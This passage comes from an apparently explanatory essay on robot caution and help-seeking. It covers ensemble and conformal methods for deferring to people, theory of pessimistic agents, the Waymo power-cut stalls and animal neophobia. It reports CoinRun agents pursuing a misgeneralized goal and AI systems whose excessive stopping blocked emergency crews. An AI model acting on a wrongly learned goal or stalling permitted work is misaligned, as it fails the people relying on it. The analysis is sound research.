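Here ā is the average of the ten proposed actions, σ² is their variance, a* is the expert's action, and τ and χ are thresholds. The expert acts whenever the condition is not met. Because the ensemble consists of policies rather than world models, the variance measures disagreement about what to do, not about what will happen. For example, the policies might disagree about whether to pass a pillar on the left or the right even though both are safe.

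Menda and colleagues reason that experts avoid danger, so states unlike those in the expert's runs are probably closer to failure. This second premise of the argument for caution is weakest where experts routinely work near a hazard, like the staircase that the delivery robot passes every day. In a test with a simulated pendulum, the researchers applied each condition separately and let the robot act in the same share of states under each. The variance condition let it act in states close to the training examples, while the comparison with the expert also let it act in states where the robot and the expert agreed by chance.

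EnsembleDAgger avoids late answers by having the expert supply an action at every step. The robot either carries out that action or compares its own action with it. *CubeDAgger* (2025), which uses EnsembleDAgger as a baseline, notes that this reduces the delay of human decisions. But it saves the expert no labour, so the method suits training better than everyday use.

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) tries to take up less of the person's time. The robot hands over control if either its novelty score or its risk score is too high. Novelty is again the disagreement between policies. Risk is one minus a learned estimate of the chance that the robot will complete its task, with later success counting for less. The risk score is meant for familiar moments that leave little room for error, such as bringing a spoon close to someone's mouth. To keep control from switching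 back and forth, the robot takes it back only when its proposed action is close to the person's and the risk has fallen below a second, lower threshold.

The user chooses a budget, the share of steps at which the robot may request a handover, and the method calculates the thresholds from it. With a budget of 1% and 10,000 states visited so far, the novelty threshold is the level that only the 100 most novel states exceed. The risk threshold is set the same way. Each score gets the full budget, so together they can cause handovers at almost twice the budgeted rate. In the main test, novelty caused handovers at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%. The budget limits requests only in conditions like those the robot has already met, and it doesn't depend on how many requests the robot needs to make.

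In that test, a simulated arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. The researchers compared ThriftyDAgger with SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger, which hand control to the person when they predict that the robot's action will differ from the person's, and with HG-DAgger, in which the person watches and decides when to intervene.

| Method | Success without help | Success with help | Handovers per successful run |
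|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 24/100 | 17/20 | 4.00 |
| LazyDAgger | 48/100 | 11/20 | 1.73 |
| HG-DAgger | 57/100 | 20/20 | 1.15 |
| ThriftyDAgger, risk only | 49/100 | 12/20 | 0.33 |
| ThriftyDAgger, novelty only | 49/100 | 18/20 | 1.39 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 73/100 | 20/20 | 1.35 |

The robot learned better when training used both scores, succeeding much more often without help. When a person could help, the novelty score alone did nearly as well as both together. With the risk score alone, the robot rarely asked for help and missed many failures.

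Whether ThriftyDAgger saves the person work depends on how long it takes to switch control at each handover. Hoque and colleagues measure the burden by adding the switching time to the number of actions the person takes per handover, then multiplying by the number of handovers. During training, ThriftyDAgger needed 0.88 handovers and 43.6 human actions per successful run, compared with 3.89 handovers and 19.8 actions for SafeDAgger, and 1.46 handovers and 13.2 actions for LazyDAgger. By this measure, ThriftyDAgger is less work than SafeDAgger if a switch takes more than about 8 steps, but less work than LazyDAgger only if a switch takes more than about 52.

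Ten people also supervised three simulated robots while playing a memory card game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 tasks on average, compared with 5.1 for both LazyDAgger and HG-DAgger. On a real surgical robot that had to route a cable around pegs, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 runs without help and in all 15 with help, using an average of 0.4 handovers per run.

### Asking what the person meant

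Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, addressed uncertainty about instructions. If a person says "put the bowl in the microwave" and there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal, a robot could predict the result of every movement perfectly and still not know which bowl the person means. Their system, KnowNo, has no world model. It uses a language model to plan from a text description of the scene:

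1. The language model writes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option for anything not listed.
2. The language model gives each option a probability, as in a multiple-choice test.
3. The robot keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the person to choose.

The threshold comes from conformal calibration on scenarios in which people have marked the right answer. With 19 such scenarios and a target of 90% success, the threshold is the second-lowest probability that the language model gave to a right answer. If the two lowest were 0.08 and 0.20, the threshold would be 0.20.

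| Option | Vague instruction | Clear instruction (plastic bowl) | Vague instruction, overconfident model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plastic bowl in microwave | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.12 |
| Metal bowl in microwave | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| Bowl in sink | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Bowl on shelf | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Not listed | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Options kept | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Robot's response | Asks | Uses plastic bowl | Uses metal bowl |

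In the last column, the robot puts the metal bowl in the microwave without asking. The guarantee allows mistakes like this in up to 10% of tasks. With a target of 95%, the threshold would fall to 0.08, so both bowls would remain options and the robot would ask. For tasks with several steps, each calibration scenario gets a single score, the lowest probability the model gave to a right answer at any step.

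Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on a real robot arm that sorted toy food according to preferences only partly stated in the instructions. The target success rate was 75%. The robot succeeded in 74% of 50 trials, compared with 38% when it always chose the most probable option and never asked for help. But it asked for help at 58% of steps and in 92% of trials. With a simpler rule, which adds options in order of probability until their total probability reaches a set level, the robot succeeded in 72% of trials but asked at 72% of steps and in every trial. The researchers made the instructions ambiguous on purpose, so help rates in ordinary use might be much lower.

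Calibration makes a poor language model ask for help more often instead of failing more often. When Ren and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5, which was biased towards certain answer letters, KnowNo still met its target by asking for more help. This works only if the model gives the right answer some probability. They also asked the language model 20 times with different examples in the prompt and counted its answers. In some scenarios it never chose the right option, and asking for more help eventually stopped improving the results. A language model can therefore repeat a mistake across prompts, much as ensemble members can share one.

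KnowNo's guarantee holds only if new scenarios resemble the calibration scenarios, the text description of the scene is correct, the robot can carry out the step it chooses, and the person answers correctly. A plastic bowl being too slippery to grip would not prompt KnowNo to ask for help.

### Choosing between a question and a correction

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, presented a system that checks whether the robot can do what the person wants. It combines a world model with language models:

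1. A robot policy proposes ten movements.
2. A DreamerV3 world model predicts the images that each movement would produce.
3. A vision-language model describes each predicted outcome in words, and the system groups matching descriptions.
4. Another vision-language model estimates the probability that each outcome is what the person asked for, and the probability that none of them is.
5. A calibrated threshold removes the improbable options, as in KnowNo.

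The robot acts if one outcome remains, asks a question if several do, and asks the person to take over if only "none of the above" remains. In Yuan and colleagues' example, the robot's movements would put a block in the back left hole, put it in the back right hole, or fail. When the person asked for the back left hole, that outcome had a probability of 0.83, so the robot could act. When the person asked for the hole on their "dominant-hand side", the left and right holes had probabilities of 0.42 and 0.39, so the robot asked which one. When the person asked for the front left hole, "none of the above" had a probability of 0.87, so the robot asked for a correction. The person then steered the arm, and the robot trained a small network to correct its movements.

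Yuan and colleagues found that vision-language models were often overconfident when asked directly. They therefore had the model first list what the person might want, with a probability for each. Suppose all ten movements put the block in the right-hand hole, and the model gives a 0.7 probability that the person is right-handed. The right-hand hole then gets 0.7 and "none of the above" gets 0.3, because a left-handed person would want none of these movements. With a threshold of 0.2, the robot would ask instead of assuming that the person is right-handed.

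They compared the share of steps that needed a person with the shares under HG-DAgger and EnsembleDAgger.

| Task | New system | HG-DAgger | EnsembleDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a cup (real robot) | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| Inserting a block (real robot) | 5% | 6% | 26% |
| Placing a nut on a peg (simulated) | 5.8% | 20% | 27% |

EnsembleDAgger asked most often, partly because its policies can disagree about movements that would all succeed. However, the comparison favours the new system because Yuan and colleagues counted each question as a single step. A person probably needs longer than that to read and answer a question, and counting each one as slightly more than a step could remove the new system's advantage over HG-DAgger on the block task.

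On the cup task, choosing movements by their predicted outcomes raised success from 35% to 80% with clear instructions and from 35% to 50% with vague ones. Adding calibration and questions raised these rates to 85% and 65%, and training on the person's corrections raised them to 90% and 80%. On the block task, the final rates were 75% and 70%, below the 85% target. Each rate comes from only 20 trials. The guarantee covers the choice between acting, asking and handing over, but doesn't ensure that the movement succeeds.

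Yuan and colleagues' method assumes that the world model's predictions and the descriptions of them are always right. If the model wrongly predicts that a vase will stay standing, the description will repeat the error and the robot may act without asking. Yuan and colleagues leave uncertainty in the world model to future work. They also discuss an earlier method that uses a world model to predict whether the robot will fail and, if so, calls a person. Because that method checks only one plan, it can ask for help when another plan from the same policy would have worked.

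### When asking can guarantee safety

Cohen and Hutter studied an idealized agent that learns to act cautiously without a definition of what counts as bad. It considers a very large set of world models, holds a degree of belief in each, and has a mentor who can act on its behalf. At each step it does the following:

1. It takes the most believable models until they cover more than a chosen share β of its belief.
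2. For each plan, it finds the lowest value that any of these models predicts, and it picks the plan whose lowest value is highest.
3. It draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to its beliefs, and calculates how well the mentor would do.
4. It lets the mentor act if the mentor's value is higher than its own worst case by more than a random margin, or if its own worst case is zero.

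Suppose the agent considers three models of the table with the vase.

| Model | Belief | Value of short path | Value of path around vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm passes easily | 70% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Arm passes slowly | 26% | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Vase falls | 4% | 0 | 0.4 |

With β = 0.90, the first two models are enough, and the agent takes the short path because that path's worst case is 0.8. With β = 0.97, the agent must include the third model, so it goes around the vase. If the third model predicted zero for every plan, the agent would defer to the mentor.

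The main safety result is that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't be the first to cause any given event that has never happened before. The proof uses a model that matches the real world until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever.

1. Until E happens, this model predicts everything as well as the true one does, so the agent's belief in it remains a fixed fraction c of its belief in the truth.
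2. If β is close enough to 1, the models the agent considers include this one.
3. Any plan that would cause E then has a worst case of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or lets the mentor act.

The probability that the agent causes E for the first time is at most (1 − β)/(cw), where w is its initial belief in the true model. If c and w are both 1%, this bound is 5% or less only when β is at least 0.999995. Having the mentor choose every action for a period beforehand can raise w.

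The result covers dangers the designers never thought of, such as breaking a vase, if the set of models is rich enough to describe them. It also covers harmless events, so the agent would probably leave it to the mentor to open a particular cupboard for the first time. Cohen and Hutter also proved that, in the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor and the probability of asking falls to zero, but they gave no limit on how long this takes.

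The proofs assume that the true world and the mentor's policy are both among the models the agent considers, and running the agent takes too much computation unless the models are very simple. A robot's ensemble might have five or ten models, all of them wrong in some way. If they share a mistake about the vase, even the most pessimistic prediction can look safe.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), an agent sees a situation at each step and either acts or asks a mentor. It doesn't need a world model. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, which the agent never observes. The aim is to make the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe nearly as high as the mentor's, while asking at a shrinking share of steps.

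They assume that advice carries over between similar situations. If π(x) is the mentor's action in x, and μ(x, a) is the probability that action a avoids catastrophe there, then

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

for some constant L. Copying what the mentor did in a similar situation x′ is therefore almost as safe as copying what the mentor would do now.

Even with this assumption, they proved that no method works in general. Suppose situations lie on a line from 0 to 1, divided into 10,000 sections, and L = 1. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other has an average catastrophe risk of 1 in 40,000. Knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help identify it in the others. An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million steps learns the answer for at most 1,000 sections. It has to guess in the rest, so it chooses the risky action at about 450,000 steps. Its chance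 of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, whereas the mentor would always avoid it.

A guarantee is possible if the mentor's policy belongs to a known family that is simple enough to learn from examples. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm gives each candidate policy in the family a weight, which falls when the policy disagrees with the mentor. The agent asks for help at random steps, which also tests its policies in familiar situations. At other steps, it picks a policy according to the weights and asks for help if the mentor has never taken the proposed action in a similar enough situation. The agent therefore asks for help even in a familiar corridor if the policy it picked proposes something the mentor has never done there.

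Both the extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of steps with questions approach zero as the number of steps T grows. If n numbers describe each situation, the bound on the share of steps with questions shrinks roughly as

T^(−1/(4n + 2))

Reducing the bound to a tenth takes a million times as many steps when the state is described by one number, and 10⁴² times as many when it is described by ten. These are worst-case upper limits, so a real agent could need far fewer questions, but the guarantee is of little use for a robot whose latent state has hundreds of numbers.

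Other assumptions of this theory also fail for robots. The theory assumes a mentor who answers within the same step, always follows the same policy and never gets tired, but people take time to answer and may have too many requests to handle. The assumption about similar situations fails if the robot measures similarity in a latent space that leaves out the vase. The theory also compares the agent with the mentor only in situations the agent reached. If a robot drives itself into a corner from which even the mentor would crash, the comparison doesn't count the driving error that led there.

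### Triggers that go off too late

Both theories assume that the agent can tell when advice would help, but experiments with the video game CoinRun suggest that trained agents may lack the information to do so. In CoinRun, an agent starts on the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes training agents on levels where the coin is always at the right-hand end, then testing them with the coin in random places. An agent may run past the coin to the end of the level, because it has learned to go right rather than to collect the coin.

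*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such agents could avoid this mistake by asking a supervisor for help. Asking consistently improved their performance, but triggers that used the agent's internal state went off only after the agent had made mistakes. Further tests suggested that the internal state didn't represent the coin at all. During training, the agent could get every reward without noticing the coin, so a trigger that used only the internal state had nothing to react to.

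Trinh and colleagues conclude that agents need richer representations and that methods for requesting help should suit how the agent was trained. Their agents learned a policy directly from rewards, without a world model, so the result may not fully apply to agents that have one. A world model that reconstructs images would be more likely to represent the coin, but its prediction error could still stay low, because a coin in the middle of a level doesn't move and the next frame is easy to predict. Ensemble disagreement could stay low for the same reason.

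Placing the coin randomly in some training levels makes the mistake less common, but the designers must know beforehand what might vary. KnowNo and Yuan and colleagues' system can detect uncertainty about their goal because they receive an instruction and can compare it with several possible outcomes. The CoinRun agent receives no instruction during the game. To ask for help before running past the coin, it would have to be uncertain whether going right was the goal.

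## The cost of too much caution

The CoinRun agents asked for help too late, but an agent can also stop or ask so often that its caution does more harm than good. The last premise of the argument for caution is that the benefits of a cautious response outweigh its drawbacks.

### Rare hazards and false alarms

The earlier rule of stopping when the expected harm, p × H, exceeds the loss from stopping, C, also applies to alarms. In this case p is the probability of harm once the alarm has gone off, which depends on both how common hazards are and how good the detector is.

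Suppose that at 1 in 10,000 time steps, the delivery robot would cause a collision by carrying on. The detector goes off at 95% of the dangerous steps and 5% of the safe ones. In 10,000 steps, it produces on average 0.95 true alarms (1 × 0.95) and about 500 false ones (9,999 × 0.05), so only about 1 alarm in 527 is true.

Stopping can still be the right response. Suppose a stop takes 10 seconds, and a collision breaks the medicine and takes 10,000 seconds, nearly three hours, to put right. By the rule, stopping is worthwhile when p is above 10/10,000, or 1 in 1,000, so it is worthwhile at 1 in 527. The table gives the expected losses over 10,000 steps.

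| Response | Lost to stops (seconds) | Lost to collisions (seconds) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never stop | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Stop at every alarm | 5,009 | 500 | 5,509 |
| Stop at every step | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 |

The alarm nearly halves the total loss, although the robot still spends 5,000 seconds idle for every 10,000 seconds of work. If only 1 step in 100,000 were dangerous, a detector with the same accuracy would raise about 5,260 false alarms for each true one, and stopping would no longer be worthwhile.

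Detection and false-alarm rates from a test therefore don't show whether an alarm is worth using in practice. Huang and colleagues' surgical test set had four failures for every success, and even a mediocre alarm is usually right when failures are that common. For half the alarms in the robot example to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% of steps to about 1 in 10,500. Conformal calibration at that rate would need at least about 10,500 exchangeable scores.

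### What a failure rate leaves out

A low failure rate can come from doing little. For example, a robot that never leaves its charging station has no collisions. Mootz and colleagues included a reference filter in their maze that used the simulator's true state, including the position of the block. With this filter, the planner reached 74% of its goals, and 3% of episodes ended in contact with a wall. With the two filters whose latent states mostly left out the block, the planner had fewer wall contacts but reached only about half as many goals.

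Several measures expose the cost, and each leaves something out.

| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Incompletions | Episodes that end with neither success nor a safety failure | Tasks that finish very late |
| Safe actions refused | Harmless actions that the filter blocked | Whether the refusals mattered to the task |
| Help rate | Steps or tasks in which the agent asks a person | How long the agent waits for an answer |
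| Time lost | Extra time compared with the same agent without the safeguard | Delays to anyone else |

Regulators have had the same gap in their data. California's Public Utilities Commission required driverless taxi companies to report collisions, but not to give detailed information about cars that stopped when they should have been moving. It has since added these "stoppage events" to the data it requires.

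### How caution defeats itself

Waiting doesn't make an unfamiliar scene more familiar. If new wallpaper sets off the delivery robot's alarm and the robot stops, the next camera image shows the same wallpaper, so the alarm stays on. Backing away helps only if the way back is familiar. In Cao and Bansal's simulation, UNISafe's interventions often took the arm into unfamiliar states from which it couldn't recover, which is one reason the arm stalled so much.

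An agent can also stall when its planner and its filter use different information. The reference filter in the maze prevented the planner from reaching its goal in 22% of episodes, even though the filter had the true state. The planner's latent state left out the block, so the planner probably kept proposing paths that the filter rejected.

Caution can also keep an agent from collecting the data that would make the caution unnecessary. MOPO penalizes uncertainty, while curiosity methods such as *Model-Based Active Exploration* reward the agent for seeking it. In the earlier example, a penalty with a weight of 2 gave the short path past the vase a score of 5 and the path around it a score of 6, so the arm went around. A bonus with the same weight gives scores of 15 and 8, so the arm takes the short path and learns what happens there. An offline planner with the penalty never takes the short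 path, so its uncertainty about that path never falls.

Applying p × H > C to one decision at a time leaves out the value of learning. Suppose an unfamiliar corridor would save the delivery robot 2 minutes per trip, but there is a 1% chance that it contains a fixed obstacle the robot would hit, losing 500 minutes. On any one trip, the expected loss of 5 minutes exceeds the saving, so the robot stays out. But one trip would reveal whether the corridor is safe. Over the next 1,000 trips, the expected saving is about 0.99 × 2 × 1,000 = 1,980 minutes, for the same expected loss of 5 minutes.

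This calculation supports exploring only where a mistake would do little harm. If the obstacle might be a patient, someone should walk the corridor first or stay beside the robot on its first trip. An agent can be both curious and cautious if it seeks out uncertainty in simulation or under supervision and avoids it when it works alone.

People adapt to frequent alarms too. Someone who checks 527 alarms and finds one real danger learns that dismissing them is nearly always right. Hospital staff call this problem alarm fatigue when it happens with bedside monitors. If the person responds to only one alarm in five, a detector that catches 95% of dangers prevents only 19% of them. Suppose a less sensitive detector catches 60% of dangers and has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, or about 17 false alarms for each true one. If the person responds to nine in ten of its alarms, it prevents 54% of dangers.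 These response rates are made up, but they show how a less sensitive detector can prevent more harm.

Adaptive thresholds can make excessive caution worse. Gibbs and Candès's update keeps the long-run alarm rate near its target, so with a 5% target the alarm would go off on about 5% of steps even in a building with no hazards.

An operator may eventually switch off the alarm, after which it detects nothing. The incentive to do this is strong because staff notice every needless stop but not the collisions the alarm prevents.

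### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had designed its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may also ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. This confirmation procedure was not an alarm based on a world model's disagreement or prediction error, but it illustrates the risk of many agents meeting the same unusual situation and all waiting for a person.

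Waymo (2026) reported to the state regulator that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. For the first few hours, the cars had no notable problems with the dark traffic lights. From about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal and answers slowed, so some cars waited at junctions. Waymo suspended its taxi service at about 5:55 p.m.

During those 11 hours, its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which they couldn't proceed without outside help. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, someone had to retrieve the car. Waymo notes that not all of the stops happened at dark traffic lights, since some resulted from ordinary traffic or other drivers' behaviour.

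CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that the cars lost their mobile connection when the power failed. Waymo's filing instead attributes the delays to the number of requests, and the company said again at the City Hall hearing that there had been too many, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. CBS News reports that about 70 remote workers are on duty at any time for the whole fleet. The fleet had more than 2,500 cars at the time of the power cut, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), so each worker covered roughly 36 cars.

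Frequent requests can quickly overload such a system. Suppose 800 cars share 70 workers, and each request takes a worker one minute. If each car asks once an hour, about 13 requests arrive per minute and the workers can answer 70, so a car usually gets its answer in about a minute. If each car asks after every five minutes of driving, the workers need 800/70, or about 11.4, minutes to answer every car once, so each car waits more than 6 minutes for every 5 it drives.

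William Riggs, an engineering professor quoted in Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), argued that the jams could have been resolved if the cars had been allowed to proceed without confirmation. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. This seems to support him, but the total may include crossings that a remote worker confirmed. Even 7,000 unaided crossings without a collision would show with 95% confidence only that the collision rate was below about 1 in 2,300. A serious collision could easily be more than 2,300 times as bad as a short wait, so we can't tell from this record whether asking for confirmation was worthwhile.

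Waymo said it had introduced the confirmations "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment and was now adjusting them to its larger fleet. It made two main changes. Staff can now mark a region as having a power cut, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. The company also gets an alert when requests about dark lights suddenly increase, so it can react sooner.

Marking a region settles the same question for hundreds of cars at once. But if the information is wrong, hundreds of cars may make the same mistake. The marking also covers only power cuts. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reported in July that Waymo cars had been involved in gridlock during the city's Fourth of July celebrations. The mayor asked for statewide standards for driverless vehicles during major events and emergencies.

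### When a stall does lasting harm

Cao and Bansal defended incompletions on the grounds that a failure is irreversible, while a stalled robot can still continue. This is a good reason to accept many stalls for each failure avoided, especially for a robot arm alone at a table. But it holds only if C in the decision rule stays small while the agent waits, and C doesn't stay small if other people need the space or the task is urgent.

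*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the city's fire, police and emergency departments, describes several such cases from the power cut. A stalled Waymo car stopped an ambulance on its way to a call, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire unit on its way to a burning building. A city transit vehicle lost 41 minutes. All the cars could drive again afterwards, but delays to emergency crews may cause permanent harm to patients and buildings.

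SFMTA identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It cautions that the cars' effects are hard to separate from those of the power cut, and that busy staff probably left many incidents unrecorded. The figures therefore show that stalls delayed emergency services, but not how much harm those delays caused.

Much of the burden also fell on people outside the company. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, totaling more than two and a half hours, and spent most of that time on hold. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency department, told the hearing that police and firefighters were becoming "a default roadside assistance for these vehicles", according to Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*. A company that counts only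 its own delays will underestimate C and be too cautious.

Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a car should not count as having reached a safe fallback if it pauses in an active lane in a way a human driver would not. He has been pushing for a minimum standard for what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". This is the same requirement as the harmless resting condition described earlier, applied to everyone on the road. He also points out that some stalled Waymo cars were blocking others, so a stop that would be harmless for one car can be harmful when many stop together.

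### Cheaper forms of caution

An agent can slow down instead of stopping. In the delivery example, if slowing down briefly adds 1 second and prevents 90% of the collisions that the detector catches, the total loss over 10,000 steps falls to 1,951 seconds, compared with 5,509 for stopping at every alarm. Slowing down would still be worthwhile if only 1 step in 100,000 were dangerous, whereas stopping would not.

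A slower robot needs less distance to stop, and it keeps receiving new images, which may show that nothing is wrong. Slowing down is less suitable where moving slowly is dangerous, as on a motorway.

Cao and Bansal's filter also adjusts its caution to the size of recent prediction errors. Because it doesn't treat unfamiliar places as failures in themselves, the backup policy can pull the arm back from the vase, the safety value can rise, and the original policy can take over again.

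**Limiting requests.** ThriftyDAgger's budget for help requests holds only in conditions like those the robot has already met, and a power cut could push a whole fleet of cars over their thresholds for requesting help at once. A fleet therefore also needs a limit based on how many requests its staff can answer, and a rule for what a car does when nobody is free, such as pulling over before it reaches a junction.

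The order in which remote staff answer requests also matters. They should free a car that blocks five others before one on an empty street. Smith suspects that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants regulators to require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures, when remote workers matter most. Companies would have to pay for backup staff even on ordinary days, which would shift some of the burden of caution from the public to them.

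**Better representations.** In the maze, the separate safety encoder roughly halved refusals of safe actions when each filter accepted about 2% of hazards. Mootz and colleagues also tested stricter and looser limits. The table gives the share of safe actions each filter refused.

| Hazards the filter may accept | Planner's latent state | Separate safety encoder | True state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 66.8% | 28.0% | 60.0% |
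| 1% | 40.2% | 20.5% | 37.7% |
| 5% | 19.5% | 11.4% | 16.3% |
| 20% | 4.1% | 4.4% | 5.0% |

The better representation reduces refusals of safe actions most when the limit on accepted hazards is strict, and not at all when the filter may accept a fifth of them. Even when given the true state, the strictest filter refused 60% of safe actions. This may be partly because its threshold is the lowest score among 598 recorded hazards, so a single hazard that the classifier mistakes for a safe action can make the filter refuse most safe actions.

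## How animals respond to novelty

Wild animals miss food if they avoid everything unfamiliar, but some caution can keep them from being eaten. Cautious robots face much the same trade-off, and biologists have studied how animals handle it.

Neophobia is the avoidance of something because it is unfamiliar. It differs from fear of a known threat, such as a mouse's fear of a cat it has already escaped. It also differs from dietary conservatism, in which an animal readily approaches a new food, and may taste it, but keeps refusing to add it to its diet. Curiosity, or neophilia, is an attraction to unfamiliar things, and an animal can show both neophobia and curiosity towards the same object.

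An animal that stays away from a new object may be timid or not hungry, so researchers need a baseline. Miller, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Socio-ecological correlates of neophobia in corvids*, tested 241 birds from ten species of the crow family. They offered familiar food on its own or beside a new object or new food, and timed how long each bird took to touch the familiar food. They measured neophobia as the extra delay caused by the new item.

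### From avoidance to acceptance

Rats eat almost anything, so they often have to decide whether an unfamiliar food is safe. *Food Neophobia in Wild Rats (Rattus norvegicus) Inhabiting a Changeable Environment* describes how a rat at first avoids the food, then stretches its neck towards it, examines it with its whiskers and sniffs. The rat then takes a small sample and moves away. If it stays well, it eats more on later visits, but if the food makes it ill within several hours, it avoids that food from then on.

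Rats tend to eat a small amount of a new food, wait, and avoid it afterwards if they become ill. The small sample limits the dose, and the wait gives any harm time to appear. Psychologists demonstrate the avoidance by letting a rat drink a new flavour, making it ill with an injection some time later, and then offering it a choice between the flavour and plain water. Rats usually choose the water. Pest controllers get around this defence with poisons that cause illness only after several days, when the rat no longer connects the illness with the bait.

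Mice approach new objects in stages. In *Striatal dopamine explains novelty-induced behavioral dynamics and individual variability in threat prediction* (2022), Akiti, Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues let 26 mice get used to an open arena, then added a new object and filmed them from above. In the first ten minutes, every mouse approached the object with its nose forward and its tail behind, a posture that probably makes escape easier. Some mice later relaxed and exposed their tails to the object, while others never did.

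Akiti and colleagues used software to divide the videos into short movements and found that one cautious approach was followed by the same cautious retreat 71% of the time. They infer that before approaching, the mouse has already settled on how it will retreat.

They also compared nine mice that met a new object with nine that met a familiar object in an unexpected place. Both groups approached cautiously at first, but the mice with the familiar object soon relaxed. An agent with a world model would have a high prediction error in both cases, because it would have expected an empty spot, but only the new object would be unlike its training data. Surprise seems to make the mice inspect an object, and unfamiliarity seems to keep them cautious for longer.

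### What sets the level of caution

Animals that grow up in danger are more wary of new things. *Living in a risky world* describes an experiment in which Brown and colleagues exposed young fish and amphibian larvae to chemicals from injured members of their own species, several times a day for four days. Afterwards the animals reacted fearfully to any new chemical, while animals kept in low-risk conditions did not. *Background predation risk induces anxiety-like behaviour and predator neophobia in zebrafish* (Thapa, Salahinejad and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar effect in another species.

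This caution seems to improve survival. According to *A neuro‐behavioural model of neophobia*, a review, Ferrari and colleagues exposed captive fish to signs of predators early in life, and these fish survived better after release into the wild. The fish may also have learned something about the predators themselves, so neophobia might not explain the whole benefit. The review adds that differences between species may be innate, and that experiments are needed to separate the effects of evolution from those of experience.

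Animals' responses to novelty depend on uncertainty as well as danger. In *Microhabitat conditions drive uncertainty of risk and shape neophobic responses*, Feyten, Ramnarine and Brown (2023) tested how wild guppies from two places with many predators responded to unfamiliar predator models and feeding patches. The responses depended on water speed, pool width and how cluttered the pool was. The researchers had expected such conditions to matter because they limit what a fish can learn about its surroundings.

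*Development of cognition in corvids* summarizes results from ten species in the crow family. Fear of new objects (neophobia) was higher in species that avoid towns, live in territorial pairs, form small flocks or store only moderate amounts of food. Individual birds also reacted consistently over time. However, ten species are too few to separate the effects of these four factors with much confidence.

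A later comparison of 136 bird species, *A large-scale study across the avian clade identifies ecological drivers of neophobia*, found that birds with specialized diets were more neophobic than those that eat many things, and migratory species more neophobic than residents. The diet result fits the rule that stopping is worthwhile when the expected harm exceeds the loss from stopping, because a specialist loses little by ignoring a new food.

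### A dopamine signal for possible threats

Dopamine is best known for signalling reward prediction errors, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. But dopamine neurons that connect to the tail of the striatum, the rearmost part of a brain region that helps select actions, behave differently. In *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling*, Menegas, Babayan and colleagues (2017) found that dopamine in the tail rose strongly when mice met a new cue, whereas dopamine in the front part of the striatum did not respond to the cue until it had been paired with a reward.

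In *Dopamine neurons projecting to the posterior striatum reinforce avoidance of threatening stimuli*, Menegas, Akiti and colleagues (2018) destroyed the dopamine neurons that project to the posterior striatum in some mice. The mice still avoided new or intense stimuli at first, but the avoidance did not last as long as it normally does. Stimulating the neurons' connections with light had the opposite effect, partly restoring avoidance of a familiar object.

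Akiti and colleagues found the same pattern in the open arena. All 17 mice without these neurons still made the cautious first approach, but they exposed their tails to the object more often than 17 mice given a sham operation. The researchers also measured dopamine in 15 other mice. It rose when a mouse was closest to the object and about to retreat, and mice with a larger rise spent less time near the object. The evidence suggests that the dopamine signal causes mice to learn to stay away, but does not trigger their first reaction.

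One way this signal differs from the prediction error of a world model is that it depends on how intense the stimulus is, as well as how unexpected. In *Dopamine in the tail of the striatum facilitates avoidance in threat–reward conflicts*, Tsutsui-Kimura, Tian and colleagues (2025) played tones of 50, 75 and 100 decibels to mice in an unpredictable order, and dopamine in the tail of the striatum rose with loudness. If the three tones came equally often, their log-probability surprise would have been the same.

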